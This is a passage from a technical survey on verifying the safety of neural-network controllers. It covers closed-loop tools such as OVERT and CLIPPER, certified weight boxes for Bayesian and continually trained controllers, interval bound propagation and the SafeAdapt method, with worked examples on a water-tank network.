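If the system has finitely many states, one can run the network in each reachable state instead of encoding it. Gross and Spieker do this for every state that the policy can reach and pass the resulting model to a probabilistic model checker. The computation needed then depends on the number of states and hardly on the size of the network. In a simplified climbing game with 40,960 reachable states and a network with 1,024 neurons, the analysis took about 22 minutes.

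The climbing policy chooses its actions at random, with probabilities computed by the network. The climber never collided with a falling object when the model included only the most probable action in each state, but a collision was certain to happen eventually when the model included every action the policy might choose. The model used in a proof must therefore turn network outputs into actions by the same rule as the deployed controller.

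### Nonlinear plants over a limited time

The incremental linearization tool from the previous section can handle the sines in the equations of a pendulum or a car, but Sidrane and colleagues explain that it would expand every ReLU into two cases at the outset, which takes far too long. Their own method, OVERT, converts the plant into a form that network verifiers can handle:

1. Break each equation into simple steps with new variables. Products become exponentials of sums of logarithms, after a shift that makes both factors positive.
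2. Enclose each curve between two broken lines, one above and one below.
3. Combine these lines with the network and unroll the closed loop over a fixed number of steps.
4. Solve the result as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Here they record, among other things, which ReLUs are on.

Sidrane and colleagues used enough line segments to keep the relative error below 2%. The extra segments affected solving time less than the ReLUs did.

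They compared OVERT with dReal and with NNV, a tool that computes sets of reachable states. Each run had a limit of 12 hours:

| System | ReLUs per step | Steps | OVERT | dReal | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 50 | 25 | proved in 77 s | no answer | no proof after 483 s |
| cart with a rotating weight | 75 | 15 | proved in 79 s | proved in 3.5 hours | no answer |

OVERT has a large advantage over a general solver on the pendulum problem because the unrolled problem contains 1,250 ReLUs. The comparison with NNV is less conclusive, because NNV was built for continuous time and Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete steps. On the cart problem, NNV was tracking nearly two million separate shapes by the eighth step.

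OVERT can also compute a box of reachable states after each step. If it keeps only the box and not the equations behind it, errors build up. For example, if y always equals x and both range from 0 to 1, then x − y is always 0, but the two intervals alone allow any value from −1 to 1. OVERT therefore keeps the equations for several steps and computes a new box only when the problem becomes too large. For a pendulum whose controller has 100 ReLUs, this method proved safety in just under 12 minutes. Using boxes alone took under 4 minutes, but they were too loose to prove safety.

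The pendulum proof covers 2.5 seconds. A proof for a limited time can extend to runs of any length if every step is safe and all the states reached after the last step lie inside the starting set, since the same argument then applies again. The pendulum proof can't be extended this way, because the controller moves the pendulum from its starting position to a different one.

Abate and colleagues use a network to simplify the plant instead of the controller. A CEGIS loop trains a ReLU network to imitate a known nonlinear plant, while dReal searches for states where the network's error exceeds a chosen ε. Once dReal finds none, the network with an error band of ε contains all behaviour of the original plant, so a safety proof for the network with this band also holds for the plant. The error band can be proven only because the plant's true equations are available for comparison.

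Each pattern that occurs becomes a mode with linear equations, and SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, computes where the state can go. On a jet engine model, this took 215 seconds, while the established tool Flow\* took 1.3. The method also verified two models with infinitely steep equations, which Flow\* can't analyse, in 19 and 59 seconds. Certifying the error took most of the time. All the proofs cover at most two units of time, and the test models are small and have no neural controller, which would add its own patterns.

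### The tools of 2025 and 2026

Recent tools rely on *branch and bound*. They compute guaranteed limits on a function over a whole range of inputs, and split the range if the limits are too loose to settle the question. For the tank network and levels from 1 to 9, simple interval arithmetic only shows that the next level is between −4 and 14. Splitting the range into four gives better limits:

| Current level | Limits on the next level |
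|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 8 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 8 |
| 5 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| 7 to 9 | 2 to 6 |

All four are within the safe range, which proves the step condition. The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can work on them at the same time.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) shows how to apply one of the leading tools of this kind to control. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts any function made of supported operations, so one function can contain the controller, the plant and the condition to be proved. It uses linear bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds, and can process tens of thousands of subregions at once.

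The tool can prove that sets are invariant under learned dynamics. In one example by Li and colleagues, the plant model is x′ = x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two layers of 16 ReLUs and x starts between −1 and 1. If the bounds on x′ also lie between −1 and 1, this interval is an inductive invariant of the model. For the interval to also be invariant for a real plant that can differ from the model by up to ε at each step, the bounds must lie between −1 + ε and 1 − ε.

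For sets with other shapes, the tool can check a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that must decrease at every step until the system reaches its resting point. The states where the function is below a given value then form an inductive invariant, if they all lie inside the region checked. The function can itself be a network. The decrease becomes too small to verify close to the resting point, so the check allows a small tolerance there.

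With an invariant set or a Lyapunov function, the tool can give a guarantee for unlimited time by analysing only one step. The engineer has to supply the set or function, or train it together with the controller. Alpha-beta-CROWN treats the weights as constants, so the result holds only for the network with those weights.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound to several steps. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, addresses a weakness of mixed-integer methods such as OVERT, which are precise but don't scale to large networks. CLIPPER joins a copy of the controller and plant for each step into a single graph and computes bounds over the whole graph. This preserves relations between steps that would be lost by using a separate box for each step.

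CLIPPER checks whether every run reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. When the limits are too loose, it can split a ReLU whose sign is undecided. It can also split the range of a state variable at a particular step, which tightens the limits on every part of the plant that uses this variable. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools for nonlinear systems.

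### Verdicts, sets of states and parameter regions

| Method | Time covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| whiRL 2.0 (2021) | unlimited for Aurora | verdict, or limits on one decision |
| template polyhedra (2021) | unlimited | set of states |
| OVERT (2021) | 10 to 55 steps in its tests | verdict, or a set of states per step |
| predicate abstraction of policies (2022) | unlimited | verdict and a set of abstract states |
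| neural abstractions (2023) | up to 2 time units in its tests | verdict and sets of states |
| alpha-beta-CROWN (2026) | one step, or unlimited with an invariant | verdict, or limits on a function |
| CLIPPER (2026) | fixed number of steps | verdict |

None of these methods returns a region of parameters, but an engineer can get one for offsets and biases by making them extra inputs of the network. In the tank example, the verifier takes the level x and the bias c as inputs. For all x from 1 to 9 and all c from 4 to 8, the next level is between 4 and 8. The step condition therefore holds for the whole interval of biases, and the start and safety conditions don't depend on c, so 4 ≤ c ≤ 8 is a safe region. Box splitting can extend it towards the exact limit of 9. Each open bias adds an input, so this is practical for a few biases but not for all the biases of a large network.

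## Proving a box of network weights safe with an invariant

Lechner and colleagues choose a *weight box*, which lets each weight of a network vary within its own interval, and search for a single inductive invariant that works for every network in the box. If they find one, the box is a safe region.

### Why their controllers need a box

Lechner and colleagues study *Bayesian neural networks*, which store a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The distribution is usually a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation σ. At every step, the controller draws a value for each weight and runs the resulting ordinary network.

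A bell curve has no end points, so a draw can return any value, however rarely. If the network for the tank had an output bias with mean 0 and σ = 0.1, a draw could in principle return 10 and overflow the tank. Lechner and colleagues therefore consider these controllers unsafe by default. They argue that a 99.9% guarantee would not be enough for a car if millions of them are on the road. They instead find a safe box around the means and discard every draw outside it.

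The box contains every setting in which each weight is within ε of its mean, with the same ε for all weights. An engineer with an ordinary network can ignore the distributions and centre the box on the trained weights.

### Removing the products

Lechner and colleagues avoid products of unknowns by encoding each product of a weight and an input as a single unknown z, with no separate unknown for the weight.

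Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. For any input h that is not negative,

0.9h ≤ z ≤ 1.1h.

Both inequalities are linear because 0.9 and 1.1 are known numbers. But if the input is −2, the product lies between −2.2 and −1.8, and the larger weight gives the smaller product. The inequalities above would then require −1.8 ≤ z ≤ −2.2, which is impossible. The solver would skip every negative input without warning and could declare an unsafe box safe.

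Inside the network this can't happen, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Only the first layer can receive negative inputs. There the encoding splits each input h into a positive part h⁺ = ReLU(h) and a negative part h⁻ = −ReLU(−h), at least one of which is always zero. The limits become

0.9h⁺ + 1.1h⁻ ≤ z ≤ 1.1h⁺ + 0.9h⁻.

For h = −2, h⁺ is 0 and h⁻ is −2, which gives the correct range from −2.2 to −1.8.

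A neuron sums many products, and the limits on those products can be summed too, so two inequalities per neuron are enough. Encoding the 65-weight network from the first section takes 34 of these inequalities and 20 ReLUs, four of which handle the signs of the two inputs.

The encoding is also exact, meaning that if the solver finds neuron values that satisfy the inequalities, some network in the box produces them. This is because a neuron's total input takes every value between its two limits as its weights move from one end of their intervals to the other. Each neuron has its own weights, so suitable weights can be chosen for all neurons at once.

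Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) write in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that mixed-integer methods can't handle such networks directly because of products of weight variables. The encoding above removes this obstacle.

If the plant is also piecewise linear, the query is a mixed-integer program like those OVERT solves. Lechner and colleagues also mention Reluplex, which allows unlimited ranges, and dReal for nonlinear conditions, but expect both to scale less well.

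### A box for the tank

The tank network from the previous section, u = ReLU(6 − x) − ReLU(x − 4), has seven weights:

- −1 and 6 in the first hidden unit
- 1 and −4 in the second hidden unit
- 1 and −1 in the output layer, with an output bias of 0

Suppose each weight and bias can vary by up to ε = 0.1, and take 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 as the candidate invariant. The level falls furthest from x = 9. The second hidden unit outputs at most 1.1·9 − 3.9 = 6 there, so with an output weight of −1.1 and a bias of −0.1, the lowest possible next level is 9 − 6.6 − 0.1 = 2.3. The highest possible next level is about 6.86. Both are inside the candidate, so every network in the box is safe. The same invariant works for ε up to about 0.169.

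### Learning the invariant

For most plants the invariant is harder to guess. Lechner and colleagues train a second network, g, to describe it. This network takes a state and returns a number, and the candidate invariant is the set of states where g is zero or higher. The search is a form of CEGIS, with g in place of a template:

1. Collect sample states. Label initial states "inside" and unsafe states "outside".
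2. Train g on the labels.
3. Check the step condition. The solver looks for a state x inside the candidate and weights in the box that lead to a next state x′ outside it. It picks the pair for which g drops the most.
4. If there is no such pair, check that the candidate contains every initial state and no unsafe state.
5. If any check fails, add the counterexample to the training data and go back to step 2. If all pass, the box is safe.
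6. Increase ε and repeat, starting from the g and the labelled states of the last success.

A failed step check doesn't show whether the candidate should exclude x or include x′. The training penalty for the pair (x, x′) is therefore a product of two terms, one that is small when g excludes x and one that is small when g includes x′, so either correction reduces the penalty.

Step 1 can include an optional procedure called *bootstrapping*, which simulates runs from random states and labels each starting state by whether its run reached an unsafe state. Some labels may be wrong because the simulations are finite, but a wrong label can only harm the training, because the solver's final checks don't use the labels.

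The step query contains one copy of the controller and two copies of g, one for x and one for x′. In two of the three benchmarks, the controller has 16 hidden units and g has 12, so the query has 40 ReLUs, not counting those that handle signs.

### Results on three plants

The benchmarks are an unstable linear system, a pendulum that the controller must keep upright, and an agent that must avoid an approaching intruder. For each plant, Lechner and colleagues tested one controller in which only the output layer varies and one in which all layers vary. The table gives the largest ε they proved safe among those they tried, with the running time:

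| Plant | Layers that vary | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | output | failed | 1.5σ, 569 s | 2σ, 760 s |
| linear system | all | 0.2σ, 3 s | 0.5σ, 6 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| pendulum | output | failed | 2σ, 220 s | 2σ, 40 s |
| pendulum | all | failed | 0.2σ, 1,729 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| collision avoidance | output | failed | failed | 2σ, 154 s |
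| collision avoidance | all | failed | failed | 1.5σ, 225 s |

The first guess was a valid invariant in only one of six cases, so the counterexamples are essential. Bootstrapping was decisive for collision avoidance and, when all layers varied, made the pendulum's box more than seven times as wide.

The code page of Lechner and colleagues lists σ as 0.1 when only the output layer varies and 0.05 when all layers do. At 2σ, each output weight can therefore move by 0.2 in either direction, while the boxes for all layers allow 0.025 on the linear system and 0.075 on the other two plants. Lechner and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi, and they warn on the code page that free solvers can handle only the linear system.

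All three plants are piecewise linear and have two or three state variables. In the supplement by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, the pendulum model replaces the sine with straight lines. Near the upright position, the line is 2/π times the angle, whereas the sine is almost equal to the angle. Gravity in the model is therefore about 36% too weak there, and the proof doesn't cover a real pendulum. Covering one would require an error band around the lines.

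In the collision task, the intruder starts five units away and comes one unit closer at every step, so the danger passes after about five steps and the guarantee for unlimited time adds little. The supplement places both the initial states and the crashes at distance 5, which would make some starting states unsafe. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who reproduces the result has to correct it.

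### Weights that change at every step

Because the controllers draw new weights at every step, the invariant has to cover every sequence of networks from the box. This condition is stricter than the definition of a safe region, so the search can fail on boxes that contain only safe settings.

The tank network with ε = 0.2 is an example. The level can leave the safe range in two steps if the weights change in between:

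| Step | Second hidden unit | Output weights | Output bias | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(0.8x − 4.2) | 1.2 and −0.8 | 0.2 | 5.25 → 7.85 |
| 2 | ReLU(1.2x − 3.8) | 1.2 and −1.2 | −0.2 | 7.85 → 0.906 |

The first hidden unit is ReLU(6.2 − 0.8x) in both steps and outputs 0 in the second. No fixed network can take both steps, because the first step requires a weak second hidden unit and the second step requires a strong one. Working through the cases shows that every fixed network in this box keeps the level between 1.1 and 7.9. The box is therefore safe, but no invariant of this kind can prove it.

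Unrolling the loop over two steps, as k-induction does, wouldn't solve the problem with this encoding. Since the weights are not variables, no constraint can force the second copy of the controller to use the same weights as the first.

### What a failed search leaves open

The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this only means it has found no proof of safety. The box may still be safe. The true invariant may be too complicated for a g with 12 hidden units, or the training may not have found it.

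In the tank example, whether the proof succeeds depends on the candidate invariant. With ε = 0.17, the set 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 fails the step check because the level can drop from 9 to 0.991. But the set 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 7.6 passes all three checks. It contains the starting levels from 4 to 6, and every next level is between 1.507 and 7.54. With the best interval for each ε, the proof works up to about ε = 0.195, which is close to the limit for changing weights.

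Lechner and colleagues leave a method for proving a box unsafe to future work. Until one exists, an engineer can sample weight settings from the box and simulate each with the weights held constant. A safety violation proves that the box contains an unsafe setting, the one used in that simulation.

### One width for every weight

The box must be centred on the means and have the same width in every direction, so the most sensitive weight limits how far all the others can vary. In the tank network, this is the weight of 1 on x in ReLU(x − 4), because it multiplies levels of up to 9. If it is kept fixed, the other six weights can each vary by 0.31 instead of 0.169, with the same invariant 1 ≤ x ≤ 9.

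Neither of these two boxes contains the other, so it would be useful to keep both. If the weights never change during a run, the union of two safe boxes is safe. If they can change, the union is safe when the same invariant proves both boxes safe, because each step stays inside the invariant whichever box the weights come from. If the boxes have different invariants, their union may not be safe, because the weights could switch from one box to the other at a state that only the first invariant contains.

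### Many boxes under one certificate

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this kind of union. The method first finds the safe actions in each state, then collects weight boxes whose networks take only those actions.

For the tank, the first part takes almost no computation. The next level is x + u, so it stays between 1 and 9 exactly when the action u is between 1 − x and 9 − x, that is, within 4 of 5 − x. Any network that satisfies this at every level from 1 to 9 is safe, and so is any sequence of such networks. The second part can then ignore the plant and check only the network.

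Zeng and colleagues work with differential equations, where the counterpart of an inductive invariant is a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B of the state that is zero or higher in every initial state, negative in every unsafe state, and increasing wherever it equals zero. A run that starts with B ≥ 0 can't cross to negative values. Their method has two phases:

1. Fit a polynomial p(x) to the network with mean weights. Then find a barrier certificate, also a polynomial, that works for every action within γ of p(x), with γ as large as possible.
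2. Draw up to 5,000 settings from the weight distributions and put a small box around each. Keep a box if all its networks stay within γ of p(x) in every state.

In the first phase, an optimiser proves that certain polynomials are never negative by writing them as sums of squares. In the second phase, the method divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it bounds the output at the midpoint and adds a limit on how much the output can change within the cell. The method returns the union of the boxes it keeps, which follows the shape of the safe region more closely than a single box can.

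Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on the controllers that Lechner and colleagues had published. The third and fourth columns give the half-width of the box around the mean. The last two give the probability that a random draw falls inside the whole safe region:

| Plant | Layers that vary | Lechner et al., half-width | Zeng et al., half-width | Lechner et al., probability | Zeng et al., probability |
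|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | output | 2σ | 2.0σ | 45% | 93% |
| linear system | all | 0.5σ | 2.3σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 90% |
| pendulum | output | 2σ | 2.4σ | 45% | 96% |
| pendulum | all | 1.5σ | 2.4σ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 82% |
| collision avoidance | output | 2σ | 3.4σ | 9% | 99% |
| collision avoidance | all | 1.5σ | 3.0σ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 95% |

The second row suggests that the earlier search stopped at 0.5σ because it could not find a proof for wider boxes, not because those boxes are unsafe. But the results may not be fully comparable, because barrier certificates apply to continuous motion and the original plants move in steps. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as more efficient, but the tables give no running times.

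The tiny probabilities are products of many moderate ones. A range of 2σ on either side of the mean covers 95.4% of a bell curve, and 0.954 to the power of 17, the number of output weights, is about 45%. A range of 0.5σ covers only 38%, so the product for 65 weights would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The published 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ fits 97 weights, the count if the positive and negative parts of each input have separate weights.

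Because the draws for different weights are independent, the controller can redraw each weight separately until its value falls in its interval of that box. At 0.5σ this takes fewer than three tries per weight on average. If the controller instead redrew all the weights together until every one fell inside the box, it would never act. The main drawback of the restriction is that the controller keeps very little of the variety that the Bayesian network learned.

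Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables, and the safe regions contained 95% to 98% of the probability. This is a clear advance over piecewise linear plants with two or three variables, but the networks still had a single hidden layer of 16 ReLUs. The number of cells in the divided state space rises quickly with the number of state variables, and Zeng and colleagues identify this division as the part that needs to become more efficient.

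Even when 95% of draws fall inside the safe region, the controller has to reject the other 5% to guarantee safety. If it drew new weights at every step and used them all, it would have less than a 1% chance of staying inside the region for 100 steps.

### Work on parts of the method

Other research looks for safe weight sets for the network alone, without the plant. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) finds separate boxes of weights for which a network gives acceptable outputs on a whole set of inputs. It adds up the boxes' probabilities to get a lower bound on the probability that randomly drawn weights are safe. Batten and colleagues improve such bounds by expanding the boxes step by step, guided by the network's gradient. On standard image-recognition tests, their bounds are up to 40% tighter than earlier ones. A similar search might find larger boxes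 for controllers, because the second phase of Zeng and colleagues' method also checks only the network.

Interval weights can also make a network smaller. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges several neurons into one and gives its connections intervals wide enough to cover the originals. Merging two neurons whose outgoing weights range from 7 to 11 gives an interval of 14 to 22, which is doubled because one neuron now has to contribute as much as two did. A mixed-integer solver then computes the range of the outputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, merging more neurons reduced the running time but widened this range.

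A merged controller could shorten the step query, and a safety proof for it would also cover the original network. But the merged controller's intervals describe the merged neurons, so they are not a safe region for the original weights.

Methods for finding a certificate have also advanced, though for systems whose weights are fixed. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses FOSSIL, a tool that automates the same loop of training, checking and adding counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop. Its training penalty covers whole sets of states instead of samples and can reach zero only if the certificate is valid everywhere, so reaching zero completes both the training and the proof. Lechner and colleagues had suggested building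 the checks into training to scale their own method. For a weight box, the penalty would also have to cover every network in the box.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) computes certified weight regions for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, using guaranteed limits on the network's outputs instead of a learned invariant.

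## Bounding network outputs over a box of weights and training inside it

Bound propagation replaces the solver with a faster calculation. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's outputs in turn, covering all inputs and weights in given ranges at once. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) used it to check 10,500 weight boxes for an aircraft-warning network with 512 hidden units in 136 seconds, or about 13 milliseconds per box. The checks covered single decisions, not a closed loop. The limits are often too wide to prove that a safe box is safe.

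### The tank network with interval weights

The simplest version, *interval bound propagation*, keeps one interval for each neuron. The tank network u = ReLU(6 − x) − ReLU(x − 4) has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. In this example, each of its seven weights can vary by up to 0.1, as in the previous section, and levels range from 8 to 9.

When a weight and an input each vary over an interval, their product is smallest and largest when both are at endpoints of their intervals. Wicker and colleagues compute the product for all four combinations of endpoints and keep the smallest and largest, so negative inputs need no special treatment.

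1. In the first hidden neuron, a weight from −1.1 to −0.9 times a level from 8 to 9 gives −9.9 to −7.2. Adding the bias, 5.9 to 6.1, gives −4 to −1.1, so the ReLU returns 0.
2. In the second, a weight from 0.9 to 1.1 gives 7.2 to 9.9. With the bias, −4.1 to −3.9, this becomes 3.1 to 6, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.
3. The output neuron multiplies that by a weight from −1.1 to −0.9, which gives −6.6 to −2.79. With the output bias, the action is between −6.7 and −2.69.
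4. The next level is therefore between 8 − 6.7 = 1.3 and 9 − 2.69 = 6.31.

Applying the same steps to all levels from 1 to 9 at once only places the next level between −5.7 and 14.82. As with fixed weights, splitting the range gives tighter limits:

| Current level | Limits on the next level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3.24 to 8.82 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.50 to 8.84 |
| 5 to 6 | 1.93 to 7.50 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.72 to 6.70 |
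| 7 to 8 | 1.51 to 6.12 |
| 8 to 9 | 1.30 to 6.31 |

All six rows stay between 1 and 9, so 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is an inductive invariant for every network in the box. With narrower parts, the method can prove this invariant for boxes with half-widths up to the exact limit, about 0.169.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a variant that stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius. In step 3 it would give a slightly looser interval, −6.6 to −2.5. But it needs only ordinary matrix multiplications, and bounding the whole network takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating it once.

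### Why depth loosens the bounds

For a fixed level, the limits on the tank network are exact, because it has one hidden layer and each neuron has its own weights. Deeper networks lose this property, even if all their weights are fixed. Suppose every layer has two neurons, which compute the sum and the difference of the previous layer's outputs:

a′ = a + b, b′ = a − b.

Assume suitable biases keep every ReLU on, so only the widths of the intervals matter. The second layer outputs a′ + b′, which equals 2a, and a′ − b′, which equals 2b. If a and b can each vary by 1 in either direction, each of these outputs can vary by 2. Interval propagation gives 2 after one layer and 4 after two, because it treats a′ and b′ as independent and so misses that b cancels in their sum. After ten layers, the true variation is 32 and the computed one is 1,024.

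*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect for networks with fixed weights and varying inputs. It defines *tightness* as the width of the narrowest correct interval divided by the width of the computed one. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the tightness is about 0.056. Tightness varies inversely with the square root of the network's width, but shrinks exponentially with its depth.

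Interval weights add variation at every layer, and later layers magnify that variation. If both biases in the first layer of the ten-layer example vary by 0.1, the computed limits widen by 51.2 in each direction, although the true effect is at most 3.2. The same change in the last layer widens them by 0.1. A search for a large box will therefore allow wider parameter intervals in the later layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers can become effectively frozen in deep enough networks.

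If the controller picks the action with the highest score, one way to tighten the bounds is to bound the differences between scores instead of each score separately, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. Suppose two scores are w₁·h + 1 and w₂·h, where h is between 0 and 5 and both weights are between 0.95 and 1.05. Their separate ranges, 1 to 6.25 and 0 to 5.25, overlap. But their difference is 1 + (w₁ − w₂)·h, and w₁ − w₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the first score is always higher by at least 0.5.

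The bounds can also be straight lines instead of constants. In Wicker and colleagues' aircraft tests, this took about five times as long and gave slightly better results. For one property, the proven probability that a randomly drawn network is safe rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends CROWN, a method that passes such lines backwards through the network, to interval weights. This is complicated because the sign of a weight determines whether the upper or the lower line applies, and an interval that contains zero has no definite sign.

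Training can also make the bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues trained a small image classifier on its own interval bounds and raised its tightness to 0.98. But training on the bounds lowers accuracy. On a slightly larger network, it gave a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 0.001 and 81.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

### The largest box around the trained weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their certified regions *locally invariant domains*. Such a domain is a connected set of weight settings that contains the trained weights, and every setting in it meets a given specification. "Invariant" here means that the specification still holds when the weights change within the set. It does not refer to the states a closed loop can reach.

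An engineer who wants to use the domain as a safe region for a controller therefore has to choose a specification that implies the closed loop is safe, since a high share of acceptable actions does not guarantee this.

The aim is to find the largest domain. Since arbitrary shapes are intractable, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to families of simple shapes such as boxes, and leave the measure of size open. *SafeAdapt*, which applies their method to controllers, centres a box on the trained weights and maximises

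log α₁ + log α₂ + … + log αₙ,

where αᵢ is the half-width for weight i. This is the logarithm of the product of the half-widths, so maximising it maximises the volume of the box. Unlike in Lechner and colleagues' boxes, each weight can have its own width.

Suppose the tank network's weights are fixed except in ReLU(x − 4), where the weight on x can vary by up to a and the bias by up to b. The next level is lowest when x = 9, where it can fall to 4 − 9a − b. The set 1 ≤ x ≤ 9 is therefore an inductive invariant exactly when 9a + b ≤ 3. The largest box with equal half-widths has a = b = 0.3. Maximising log a + log b instead splits the 3 equally between 9a and b, which gives a ≈ 0.167 and b = 1.5. This box has nearly 2.8 times the area.

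A real network has no such simple formula for the limit, so the search uses gradients. It replaces the specification with its bound from interval propagation and subtracts a penalty from the size of the box when the bound is violated. The search alternates between adjusting the half-widths and adjusting the weight of the penalty. The final box may still slightly violate the specification, so a separate bound computation has to confirm that it doesn't.

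A box with a large volume isn't necessarily useful. If a weight multiplies an input that is always zero, its interval can grow without limit and increase the box's volume, although changing that weight has no effect on the network's output. In one of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' runs, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early. They therefore save boxes periodically during the search and certify each one. After an update, they can choose the box nearest to the new weights.

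### How much the boxes let a classifier learn

The experiments test whether a classifier can learn new tasks without losing accuracy on old ones. The specification is a minimum accuracy on the old task, estimated from a sample. If the sample is separate from the data used to choose the box, 10,000 examples are enough to bound the true accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

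For Split-MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into five tasks with two digits each. The network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. After each task, they computed a new box and intersected it with the earlier ones, so the remaining weights met every specification. Average accuracy was competitive with that of established methods that give no guarantee.

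How well the network learned depended on which weights could change. In a test with two tasks, accuracy on the second was 20% with an ordinary box. When the researchers used a little data from the second task to identify the weights it needed most and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such data, the best result was 39%. These figures are averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points.

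A two-task run took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to compute the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it, took 70 seconds.

The researchers also applied the method to text classifiers built on large language models. They kept the language model fixed and certified only a linear layer on top, so the interval bounds did not loosen by passing through many layers. The results therefore do not show that the method can certify all the weights of a large model.

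### From safe actions to a box of safe controllers

SafeAdapt replaces the accuracy requirement with one about actions. In Frozen Lake, one of its test environments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The agent learns one map, the *source task*, and then a second map with holes in different places. The aim is to learn the second map while remaining provably safe on the first.

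The engineer first labels an action unsafe in a state if it could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. A state is *critical* if at least one of its actions is unsafe. For each critical state, the method stores the list of safe actions. For example, if there is a hole to the right of a cell, the list for that cell is up, down and left. The labels can come from a simple rule, such as "never step towards an adjacent hole", so nobody has to write the lists by hand.

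The network scores every action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. A setting meets the specification if, in every critical state, the chosen action is on the list of safe actions. This condition is either true or false, so it provides no gradient to guide the search for a box. SafeAdapt therefore uses *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1 and keeps their order. The *surrogate* for a state is the total probability of its safe actions.

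With M safe actions, a surrogate above M/(1 + M) guarantees that a safe action wins:

- The average probability of a safe action is above 1/(1 + M), so the most probable safe action is also above it.
- The unsafe actions share what is left, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so each of them is below it.

For three safe actions the threshold is 0.75. It can't be lower, because three safe actions could have about 0.247 each, for a total of 0.74, and an unsafe action with 0.26 would still rank highest. If the number of safe actions differs between states, the method uses the largest M for all of them, which is valid because the threshold rises with M.

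A lower total doesn't prove the policy safe or unsafe. Safe actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 add up to 0.7, but the first is still more likely than an unsafe action with probability 0.3. (The paper's appendix has a counterexample to one item in its Proposition 1, which says that a total below the threshold proves a policy unsafe.) Multiplying all scores by the same number greater than 1 helps in such cases, because it raises the highest probability without changing the order. With a factor of 3, the total of 0.7 becomes about 0.82.

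Below the threshold, the surrogate can rise as a policy becomes unsafe. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the surrogate is 0.60 and the policy selects a safe action. If these probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the surrogate rises to 0.61, but the policy selects the unsafe action. The search therefore has to keep the surrogate above the threshold, not just increase it.

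Bound propagation computes an interval for each action's score that covers every network in the weight box. The surrogate is lowest when every safe action has its lowest possible score and every unsafe action has its highest. Suppose the safe scores are at least 2, 1 and 0, and the unsafe score is at most 0.5. The surrogate is then at least 0.87, so no network in the box picks the unsafe action in that state. If the bounds rule out unsafe actions in every critical state, the whole box meets the specification.

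### Training inside the box

Once the box is known, any training algorithm that changes the weights in steps can adapt the controller. After each step, the method *clips* the weights, which means it moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. If the interval is 0.75 to 0.95 and a step takes the weight to 1.02, clipping returns it to 0.95. For a box, this gives the permitted setting closest to the one the training step produced.

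Every intermediate setting is then as safe on the source task as the final one, regardless of the training data or reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the holes on the new map. It also requires the controller to always take the action with the highest score, so it doesn't cover the random actions that reinforcement learning often uses to explore.

The paper compares clipping with unconstrained training and with *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. The source-task results on a 4×4 Frozen Lake map, averaged over 10 random seeds, were:

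| Controller after learning the new map | Critical states with a safe action chosen | Safe runs | Reward on the old map |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconstrained training | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

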